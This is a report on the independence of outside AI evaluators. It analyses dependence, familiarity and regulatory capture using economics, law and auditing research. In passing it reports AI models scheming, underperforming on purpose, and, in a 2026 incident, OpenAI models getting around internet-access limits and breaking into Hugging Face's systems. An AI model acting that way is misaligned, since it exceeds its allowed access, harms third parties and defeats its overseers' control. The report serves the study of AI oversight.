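# The independence of outside AI evaluators: familiarity, regulatory capture and legal mandates

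## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and how an evaluation is done

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before releasing a model, a developer tries to find out what it can do and how it might go wrong. For example, it tests whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus or break into a company's network, and whether it would work against its developer's intentions if it had the chance. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but since 2023 a small number of outside organisations have tested the models too, and some now also review how the companies manage risk.

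### Kinds of testing

In-house testers know the model best and can see everything about it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, as saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

A developer can hire outsiders to extend its own testing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, calls this "supplementation". The contractor designs a specialised test or provides extra staff in a busy period, and judging the company's claims is not the main purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example. The company let a panel of experts use a version of a model that answers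 any request, including harmful ones. The experts tried biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model would help an expert or a novice. OpenAI then used the scores in its own assessment.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that reaches its own conclusion about a model or about the company's safety practices. It may check the developer's work, by rerunning tests or asking whether they measure the right thing, or it may apply its own methods instead. Who chooses the question and whom the answer is for matter more than payment in telling an evaluator from a contractor, since OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and some decline it. The distinction is still not always clear. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four "independent assessors", among them Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings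 of models. OpenAI named its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but an evaluation ends in findings, without anyone having to pass or fail. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood, divides evaluation into two jobs. One is generating facts by running tests on a model. The other is analysing evidence, much of it produced by the company itself, and judging what it supports. Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both, because they require different skills, but METR, the best-known evaluator, does. METR did the second job in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed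 with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and ends in a reported conclusion, as when an accountant signs off a set of accounts. An Illinois bill, SB 315, provides for a yearly audit. Certification goes further, because the certifying body vouches that a product meets the standard, often before anyone may sell it. The "conformity assessment" in the EU's AI Act is a form of certification. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes its use for systems that make loan decisions, among others. Evaluators of frontier models have been wary of certifying them. In its first year, the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early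 lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. A reader who learns today that an outside body "evaluated" a model should still take it to mean only that the body examined the model.

### The main evaluators

Few organisations can do this work, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes. The names that recur are these:

- METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long software and research tasks on their own. It also reviews developers' risk reports.
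- Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions, and asks whether the developer's safeguards would detect it.
- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how models behave and why.
- Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies how to keep an AI system under control even if the system is trying to escape it. Its staff sometimes review developers' work.
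- SecureBio tests whether models give dangerous help in biology. OpenAI used its Virology Capabilities Test on GPT-5.
- Goodfire works on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began testing in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. It tests models before release by arrangement with the companies.
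- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits within the Commerce Department's standards agency and took that name in 2025. OpenAI listed it among its partners that November, and it has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Newcomers are arriving from other trades. Anthropic now counts the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators.

### From invitation to publication

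Anyone can buy access to a released model, but a private organisation can test an unreleased one only if the developer invites it to. Developers have made only loose promises to do so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which offers outside evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's, which offers it "as appropriate". The developer therefore decides whether an evaluation happens, who does it, what it covers and how long before release it takes place. Even the US government relies on developers' consent. The Trump administration has a framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, potentially with up to 30 days' access for officials, but Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) describes it as voluntary.

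The developer then drafts a contract. OpenAI's published terms require an outside assessor to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. One of the published excerpts exempts results from publicly available versions, so a researcher who tests a released model may be freer to speak than one who had early access. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause does not specify the grounds on which the company may refuse.

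The contract also covers payment. OpenAI pays in cash or in free use of its models, and states that no payment depends on the result. METR refuses the cash but accepts the free use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the value of that use at roughly $400,000 for a single investigation at OpenAI.

The developer then gives the evaluator access, usually through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model on the company's servers and recording its responses. The developer chooses which version to provide and whether to include further access, such as a copy of the model with fewer safeguards or the model's written-out reasoning. The copy shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and the reasoning can reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI gave each of these to some outside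 teams for GPT-5. Its general policy is to grant deeper access when an evaluation needs it, but OpenAI decides when that is the case. An API does not show the evaluator how the company's own staff use the model or who monitors that use.

Testing is the step over which the evaluator has most control. Early tests mostly treated a model as a chatbot answering a user, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recalls. The AI Security Institute has used a wider range:

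- sets of questions that software grades automatically;
- longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, for example by finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system;
- probing by human experts;
- trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine.

A light, automated round of testing takes the institute a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The most thorough round takes several weeks. The developer sets the release date, so in practice it also limits how thorough the tests can be.

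In an evaluation from June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR did not have enough hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Where its own tests were insufficient, METR relied partly on the trend from earlier models and partly on "a small amount of additional information" from Anthropic.

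The developer reads the draft before anyone else, and the contract determines how much it may remove. The two best-documented cases come from engagements that went deeper than usual. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR also changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers how far they rested on the missing material, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

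The developer usually publishes a summary of the findings in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and the evaluator sometimes publishes a longer report. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that a developer might ask for, which would let it withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also let them withhold a bad result. The decision to release the model stays with the developer throughout.

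### Why 2026 changed the subject

The evaluations described so far concern models being prepared for public release, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that occurred during internal testing. Its models had got around limits on their internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying how the models had behaved, and by September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was asking whether OpenAI had restricted what they could see. Charnock and colleagues list similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Outside evaluators with only API access would have had little chance of catching the weakness beforehand, because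 it lay in how the companies contained and monitored their own models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who get access like an employee's to systems, staff and documents. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Outside experts responded with a letter of conditions, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026). A METR team had begun to receive its access at Anthropic by mid-October, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI's four agreements followed in November.

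### Dependence and familiarity

An evaluator embedded in a company sees far more than one with only API access, but it works beside the people it is assessing, and the company can withdraw its access. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. This objection combines two different worries about independence.

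An evaluator that depends on a company may hold back for fear of losing something the company controls, above all access to the next model. In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It had also worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in, and this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. The footnote is good evidence that the relationship influenced how METR wrote the report, but it doesn't show whether a less dependent investigator would have reached different findings. Some evaluators also depend on developers less than others do. Shlegeris says that Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers.

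The other worry is familiarity, meaning sympathy and shared assumptions, which can influence an evaluator without any threat or payment. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An evaluator in that position might not fear the company but could still give a friend's explanation the benefit of the doubt, or fail to ask a question that nobody in their circle would think to ask.

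A remedy for dependence may not reduce familiarity, and vice versa. A law that guaranteed METR access to every new model would remove much of the fear of losing access but would not affect the friendships. Replacing METR's staff every few years would weaken the friendships, but the new staff would still need the company's permission to test its models. Does either kind of closeness make evaluators less critical of AI companies, and would a legal duty to undergo evaluation change that? The answers may differ for dependence and familiarity.

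## What regulatory capture means and whether it can happen to private evaluators

Scholars of regulation have long worried about examiners who grow too close to an industry. They call the result regulatory capture, which roughly means that a regulator with a duty to protect the public serves the industry it oversees instead. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes a description from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney explained that the Commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little. He also predicted that as it aged, it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things".

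The political scientist Marver Bernstein drew on this letter in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which describes the life cycle of a regulatory commission. Public anger at an industry leads to a new commission, which starts out eager. Then the public loses interest, while the commission keeps dealing with the same companies. Even if the companies pay it nothing, the commission avoids conflict with them in maturity and mostly protects them in old age.

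The economist George Stigler gave a harsher account in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Industries often want regulation, because the state can keep out their competitors. Stigler wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit". His examples included state weight limits on trucks and the licensing of occupations. A few producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each stand to lose a little. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists what organised producers can offer politicians, including campaign money and a job after politics. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers now treat it as the founding text. "As a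 rule" is too strong, and another retrospective in ProMarket lists that sentence first among the article's weaknesses.

In Bernstein's account of capture, commissioners gradually come to sympathize with the industry they regulate. Stigler describes an exchange in which politicians provide regulation that favors an industry in return for votes and money. These accounts roughly correspond to the worries about AI evaluators' familiarity with developers and dependence on them, respectively.

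### A definition and a standard of proof

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators blamed capture for almost any failure of regulation. Carpenter and Moss wanted a narrower meaning. On their definition, capture occurs when regulation consistently moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should show:

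- what the public interest was in this case, in terms specific enough for someone to prove them wrong;
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- that the industry set out to bring this about, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Allegations often leave out the last of these. It is easy to show that a company benefited from a decision or had a motive to influence it, but almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which a son argued bitterly with his father days before the father's death. The son is a reasonable suspect, but the argument alone wouldn't justify a conviction. Olney's letter isn't sufficient proof either, since it records one interested person's prediction about the Commission and nothing the Commission did. They think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished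 agency that controlled entry to the US airline market, comes closest to a full proof, but even there they find the evidence on the airlines' part in it incomplete. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real cases.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the regulator does less good than it should, but the public is still better off than with no regulator. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulator. Stigler and his contemporaries mostly had in mind rules that keep competitors out. More recent critics complain that companies weaken rules or prevent their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In AI evaluation, corrosive capture might mean a test that nobody runs or a warning placed in an appendix.

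### Influence without payment

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. While the case was in the courts, Citibank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that defined late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this meant that the fees were subject only to the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business because those rules suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

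Kwak (2014), a law professor, uses the case in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* to show why capture is hard to establish. The regulator seemed to be serving the bank's interests, but its officials may have believed the respectable argument that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak asks why regulators in the two decades before the crisis so often found this kind of argument persuasive when it favoured the banks.

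Kwak thinks part of the answer is cultural capture, which works through identity, status and relationships. People tend to trust those they see as members of their own group. When a team from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the agency that supervised the bank, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Status matters most when officials can't judge an argument for themselves. Regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model still knew that famous economists endorsed it. Relationships can also create sympathy. After a friendly meeting at the US Treasury, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman felt more sympathetic to the officials there and said he had been "corrupted, a little".

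Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where examiners resemble the people they examine and know them socially, where the industry is prestigious and has a purpose examiners can believe in, and where the issues are highly technical. Kwak had banks in mind, but the description fits AI evaluation at least as well.

Cultural capture is also harder to reverse than bribery. An official who takes bribes would switch sides for a better offer, but one who has absorbed a belief from colleagues and friends may not know where it came from. This also makes cultural capture very hard to prove. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, since every regulatory decision has several possible explanations.

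Even for cultural capture, Carpenter and Moss require that the companies cultivated the sympathy on purpose and for their own benefit. Under their definition, sympathy that simply grows out of a shared university or office is familiarity rather than capture, though it may do the same damage.

### What it takes to buy silence

Dependence is easier to model. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considers three parties: a principal who wants information, an agent whose conduct is in question, and a supervisor who can see more of that conduct than the principal. One of Tirole's examples is a bank, an auditor and a firm being taken over. In AI evaluation, the principal is the public, the supervisor is the evaluator and the agent is the developer.

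If the principal can see every payment, it can pay the supervisor a fixed fee whatever the report contains, so the supervisor gains nothing by lying. But the agent may also be able to give the supervisor something that the principal can't see, or can't prove to be a reward, which Tirole calls a hidden transfer. The fixed fee then gives no protection, because the supervisor gains nothing by telling the truth either. In Tirole's starkest example, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's output for faults, and the employer observes only that the goods arrived. If the engineer and the worker can make a private deal, the engineer's reports are worthless and the employer would do better not to hire one. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) later developed a full theory of regulatory capture in the same tradition.

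A simple version of the argument fits in one line of algebra. An evaluator has found a danger, which it can report or hide. A report would cost the company D, perhaps by delaying a release, so the company will spend up to D to prevent it. Each unit that the company spends on a side benefit is worth k to the evaluator. Usually k is below 1, because a discreet favour is worth less than the cash it costs. The most that the company can offer is therefore worth kD. If w is the evaluator's reward for reporting, over and above what it would get for silence, it will report only if

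w ≥ kD.

Suppose the delay would cost the company $40 million, and each dollar it spends on a side benefit is worth 10 cents to the evaluator (k = 0.1). The reward for reporting must then be at least $4 million. If the reward were only $1 million, the company could spend $15 million on a side benefit worth $1.5 million to the evaluator and still save $25 million.

Real evaluators have other reasons to be honest, because they have consciences and would lose their reputation if the truth came out. If these reasons are worth h, the condition becomes w + h ≥ kD. OpenAI's rule that no payment to an outside assessor depends on the result removes the most obvious reason to flatter the company, but it also sets w at zero, so h alone must be at least kD.

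Tirole argues that hidden transfers are seldom money, because cash is too easy to use as evidence. Defence contractors instead give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, add that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas officials can expect a job without one because they can see how the industry has treated their predecessors.

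Continued access to a developer's models could work in the same way, even if no one mentions it. Access may cost the developer little and be worth a great deal to the evaluator, so k could be above 1. But if an evaluator values its access at $2 million, the threat of losing it has, by itself, no more influence than a $2 million payment would, however much the company has at stake.

Tirole also explains why long relationships are risky. No court would enforce a deal to hide a danger, so the agent and the supervisor have to enforce it themselves by rewarding each other over time. The agent is well placed to do this because, unlike the principal, it knows roughly what the supervisor saw and can tell whether the supervisor kept quiet.

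Tirole counts "mutual affection and respect" among the hidden transfers, so the model can represent an evaluator who recognises a danger and keeps quiet to spare a friend, but not one whose trust in the company prevents them from recognising it. Rewarding reports would not help in the second case, because the evaluator sincerely believes there is nothing to report.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

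Capture depends on whether a company's influence changes what the public learns. Suppose a company pays an examiner who dislikes it and who publishes damaging findings. The payment gives the examiner a motive for leniency, but the findings are not lenient, so there is no capture. If the same examiner cut a damaging paragraph to keep the contract, that might be capture, even if the examiner still disliked the company.

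An evaluator who takes no money from a company but assesses friends there may well write too favorable a report. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is capture only if the company encouraged or exploited the friendships to get such a report. The public is misled either way, so an evaluator that nobody has captured is not necessarily independent.

An evaluator that shares the developer's view of which risks matter is harder to classify. Both might think that engineered pandemics matter far more than a chatbot's effect on teenagers, so neither examines that effect closely. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of the original paper was separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology". If the evaluator held its view before it met the developer, the developer didn't cause it. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick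 one that already agrees with it, and if it chose for that reason, the element of intent is present. This may be the easiest route to capture in AI evaluation, because developers currently choose their evaluators and don't have to change anyone's mind.

Finally, an evaluator may be lenient because the company is safe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but that agreement alone could not show whether METR was independent, because both an honest evaluator and a captured one would agree with a company that was right.

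Several kinds of evidence could help separate these cases. Reviewers with and without ties to a company could judge the same evidence with the company's name removed. Later incidents could show whether an evaluator's mistakes usually favour the company, since honest mistakes should sometimes be too harsh. Successive drafts would show what changed after the company commented. Intent is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence would be the company's own messages about why it hired or dropped an evaluator. METR's admission that worries about future access affected its drafting is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that OpenAI sought that influence. Somebody also has to judge this evidence, and an article in ProMarket notes that there are no agreed measures of capture and too few qualified people to apply such measures without bias. That shortage is probably worse in AI, where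 few organisations can do the underlying evaluation work.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) measured capture among inspectors of Australian nursing homes and found three distinct forms: identification with the industry, sympathy with the problems that particular homes had in meeting standards, and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Hoping to move to an industry job predicted identification and sympathy, but having come from one did not.

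A rule against hiring examiners from the industry and a rule against their leaving for it would therefore address different attitudes. The second result also suggests that dependence and familiarity overlap more in practice than in theory, because the inspectors who wanted something from the industry were also more sympathetic to it. Perhaps people who like an industry want to work in it, or perhaps wanting to work in it makes them more sympathetic. Kwak suggests that officials who stand to gain from leniency come to believe that leniency is right, because this spares them an uncomfortable conflict. These findings are about attitudes, though, and a sympathetic inspector may still have written accurate reports.

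### Whether a body without power can be captured

Some would object that none of this applies to private evaluators, because Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens to regulation, "in law or application". METR and its peers write no rules, impose no fines and cannot stop a release. A developer that dislikes its evaluator can stop inviting it, so it has little need to capture it. On this view, a compromised evaluator is a supplier that flatters its client, and the remedy is for readers to discount what it writes.

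Olney's letter suggests that an evaluator can be captured even if it has no legal power. Olney thought the Interstate Commerce Commission useful to the railroads because it did so little while the public believed that someone was supervising them. Carpenter and Moss add that a regulator's mere existence gives an industry legitimacy, since the industry can point to it when critics complain. An AI company can use an outside evaluation in the same way, capturing the assurance that the public and lawmakers rely on. If legislators put off a law because outsiders are already checking the models, a softened report has affected regulation. The capture could even be strong in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because without an evaluation people might have stayed wary, or the government might have tested the model itself.

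The reply is sound, but only where somebody relies on the evaluation. If lawmakers ignore a report, there is no point in capturing the evaluator who wrote it, so anyone who alleges this kind of capture needs to identify a decision that the report influenced. That would be much easier if a law gave evaluators' reports legal effect, because the reports would then be part of how the law is applied.

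### Bringing in a third party

In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argue that the features of inspection that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. The usual remedies for capture are to limit inspectors' discretion, make one agency responsible for several industries, and rotate staff, but all of these make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite even conclude that some capture is desirable. One can imagine an inspector who serves the public better by overlooking a paperwork fault in return for the quick repair of a dangerous one. Losing cooperation would be a serious problem for AI evaluators, who see a developer's internal systems only with its consent.

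Ayres and Braithwaite would instead give public-interest groups a formal role. In Kwak's description, such a group has full access to the regulatory process and can itself take action over violations. Groups compete with one another, which should make it harder for a company to win them over.

The algebra above shows how this could help. If an evaluator and a public-interest group have seen the same evidence and either can expose it, the company has to buy the silence of both out of the same D. It is then enough for their reasons for honesty to add up to kD. In the earlier example, $2 million each would be enough, compared with $4 million for a lone evaluator. But the gain disappears if the group can't see the evidence, or if it already shares the company's view of what counts as a danger.

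*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of these proposals, argues that they don't take the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" seriously enough, and doubts that the proposals would make regulation serve the public better. A public-interest group may have its own agenda, and companies can court it as they court regulators. Kwak points out that even academics can be captured. In AI evaluation, the evaluators also include nonprofits such as METR, the kind of organisation that would normally act as the third party. Some other group would have to watch them and would need to see the same confidential evidence.

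## How familiarity affects an examiner's judgement

Before publishing a report, an evaluator decides what to test, which results look odd, whether to believe the company's explanation of them, and how strongly to word the conclusion. Fear of losing something the company controls matters mostly at the end, when the evaluator already knows what it has found. But sympathy for the company can influence all of these choices, often without the evaluator noticing.

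### Five threats and six routes

The accountancy profession met this problem long before AI companies existed, because companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. Its international code of ethics lists five threats to an accountant's objectivity:

- Self-interest: the accountant has a financial or other stake in the outcome.
- Self-review: the accountant has to judge work or advice that they or their firm supplied earlier.
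- Advocacy: the accountant has promoted the client's position so strongly that they can no longer judge it objectively.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work.
- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively.

The self-interest and intimidation threats cover what this report calls dependence, and the report takes the term "familiarity" from the familiarity threat. Self-review and advocacy don't fit neatly under either dependence or familiarity. For example, an evaluator that helped a developer design a safeguard and later tests it has a reason to find that it works, even if the evaluator needs nothing from the developer and has no friends there.

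Closeness to a company can soften a report in at least six ways:

| Route | Dependence or familiarity? | Threat in the accountants' code |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in people one knows | Familiarity | Familiarity |
| Reluctance to harm friends | Familiarity | Familiarity |
| Adoption of the company's framing | Familiarity | Familiarity, sometimes advocacy |
| Motivated reasoning | Either | Any of the five |
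| Hope of a job | Dependence | Self-interest |
| Fear of losing access | Dependence | Self-interest, or intimidation if the company applies pressure |

Trust matters because an examiner can't check everything and has to take some people's word. Suppose a model behaves strangely in a test, and an engineer at the company blames a bug in the testing software. An evaluator who has known the engineer for ten years may accept this and move on, whereas a stranger would rerun the test. The evaluator may be right, from experience, to trust the engineer's honesty, but an honest engineer can still be wrong about the bug.

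Reluctance to harm friends is more conscious, because the evaluator sees the problem but plays it down to protect people it knows. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, point out that auditors know their clients personally and understand what a bad report would do to them, while the investors who rely on the report are strangers. The imbalance may be greater in AI, because an evaluator may well know the team whose release it would delay, but nobody can name the people the model might harm.

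An examiner can also adopt a company's framing simply by hearing it more often than any other. An article in ProMarket suggests this may happen to lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They deal with defence lawyers throughout an investigation but rarely meet the lawyers who bring private suits on behalf of investors, so they may absorb the defence side's hostility to those suits. This is conjecture, but AI evaluators are in a similar position. They may spend weeks with staff who think a fault can be fixed in the next version, and no time with anyone who thinks it is a reason to hold back the current one.

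Motivated reasoning is the habit of looking harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence. Dependence and familiarity can each create the motive. An evaluator might want a result to be harmless because it hopes to be invited back, or because it likes the people who built the model. Either way, it can end up sincerely believing that the result is harmless. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their account of this process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

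People tend to think of bias as a kind of corruption, so when accused of bias they often deny being corrupt. In 2004 the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a case in which his friend Dick Cheney, the vice president, was a defendant. The two had recently gone on a duck hunt, and Scalia had flown there on Cheney's official plane. Scalia replied that the nation was in deep trouble if people could reasonably think a justice could be "bought so cheap". That is a fair answer to an accusation of bribery, but it doesn't address the possibility that a friend's arguments sounded better to him.

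An examiner who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to please it or to impress it, and impressing it may require the opposite behaviour from pleasing it. This difference is central to the evidence on lawyers below. Fear of losing access is easier to analyse.

### The price of losing access

Let b be the value to an evaluator of publishing a damaging finding, including a clear conscience and a reputation for candour. Let V be the value of its continued access to the company's models, and let q be the added chance of losing that access if it publishes. An evaluator that weighs these against each other will publish only if

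b > qV.

Only the added chance of losing access counts towards q, because an evaluator might lose its access even if it keeps quiet. If the chance of losing access is 10% when it keeps quiet and 60% when it publishes, q is 0.5.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that b = 3, V = 10 and q = 0.5, in arbitrary units. The expected loss from publishing is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than 3, so the evaluator withholds the finding. It would publish if q fell below 0.3, perhaps because the company had tolerated harsh reports before, or if V fell below 6, perhaps because other developers offered similar access. Redwood, which could survive without official relationships with developers, presumably has a lower V than an evaluator whose whole programme depends on them.

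This can happen without any threat from the company, because it depends on the evaluator's own estimate of q. The evaluator has little to base that estimate on, since developers seldom explain why they stopped inviting someone. A cautious evaluator may therefore censor itself to please a company that wouldn't have minded the criticism.

V need not reflect selfish motives, either. An evaluator may value access because it expects its future work to protect the public. It can then reason, perhaps correctly, that suppressing one finding now will let it catch something worse next year. METR's worry that its report on the Hugging Face incident might discourage developers from inviting investigators was of this kind. But an evaluator could use the same argument next year to justify suppressing another finding.

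In practice an evaluator can usually apply the same test to each passage of a draft, instead of publishing all of it or none. Suppose one paragraph accounts for 1 of the 3 units of value but 0.35 of the 0.5 added risk. Without that paragraph, the report is worth 2 and the expected loss is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so the evaluator publishes the rest. Readers see a critical report and cannot tell that its most important paragraph is missing. Access dependence may therefore show up more in changes of wording and emphasis than in unpublished findings.

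Like Tirole's model, this one leaves out unconscious sympathy. Imagine, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator with no ties to a company would recognise 80% of the serious dangers in its models, while one with friends there would recognise 60%, because it accepts more of the company's explanations. A law that guaranteed access would reduce q to zero, and both evaluators would then publish everything they recognised. The one with friends would still miss 40% of the dangers, twice as many as the other, and would not believe it had withheld anything.

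### Bias that survives a reward for accuracy

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman ran three experiments to test whether people can disregard a client's interests when they have a reason to.

The first study involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later asked to have their answers left out. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor who was thinking of buying into it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

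This difference of eight percentage points is notable because the auditors had no real client, no fee, and nobody to whom they had to justify their answers. They also had reasons to be strict. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. Their own estimates of the correct figures also leaned towards whoever had hired them, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

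For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on its value. They were then told to be as impartial as possible and gave the experimenters an estimate that the clients never saw. Each agent would earn an extra $3 if this estimate came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million.

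The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups had the same documents and the same reward for accuracy, but the side they had been assigned to influenced their estimates. When asked, they admitted to some bias but greatly underestimated it. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

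How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates, whether they received a fixed sum, earned more if their client got a better price, or hoped the client would reward them with further business. But it did affect what they told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for further business endorsed the client's own valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and most of the changes they suggested would have moved the valuation further in the client's favour.

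Moore and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Someone who takes a client's side for money can tell themselves they did it for the money, so they needn't change their mind about the facts. Someone who does so out of loyalty doesn't have that excuse, and the easiest way to feel consistent is to believe what they said. If that's right, an evaluator that refuses a developer's money may be removing the influence it would have recognised most easily. But the experiment had only about 19 agents in each pay group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money on belief.

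The third experiment bears most directly on familiarity. All the agents now received a fixed fee. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but getting to know the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients were about $2 million less biased than the rest, but this could also be due to chance.

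The experiment doesn't show that familiarity is harmless, because a few minutes of small talk are a poor substitute for years of friendship. But this research shouldn't be cited as proof that friendship distorts judgement. It shows that taking someone's side distorts judgement, which accountants call the advocacy threat. The agents had to argue for a client and then judge the same question impartially. An AI evaluator that advises a developer privately and then assesses it for the public faces the same order of tasks, even if it has no friends at the company.

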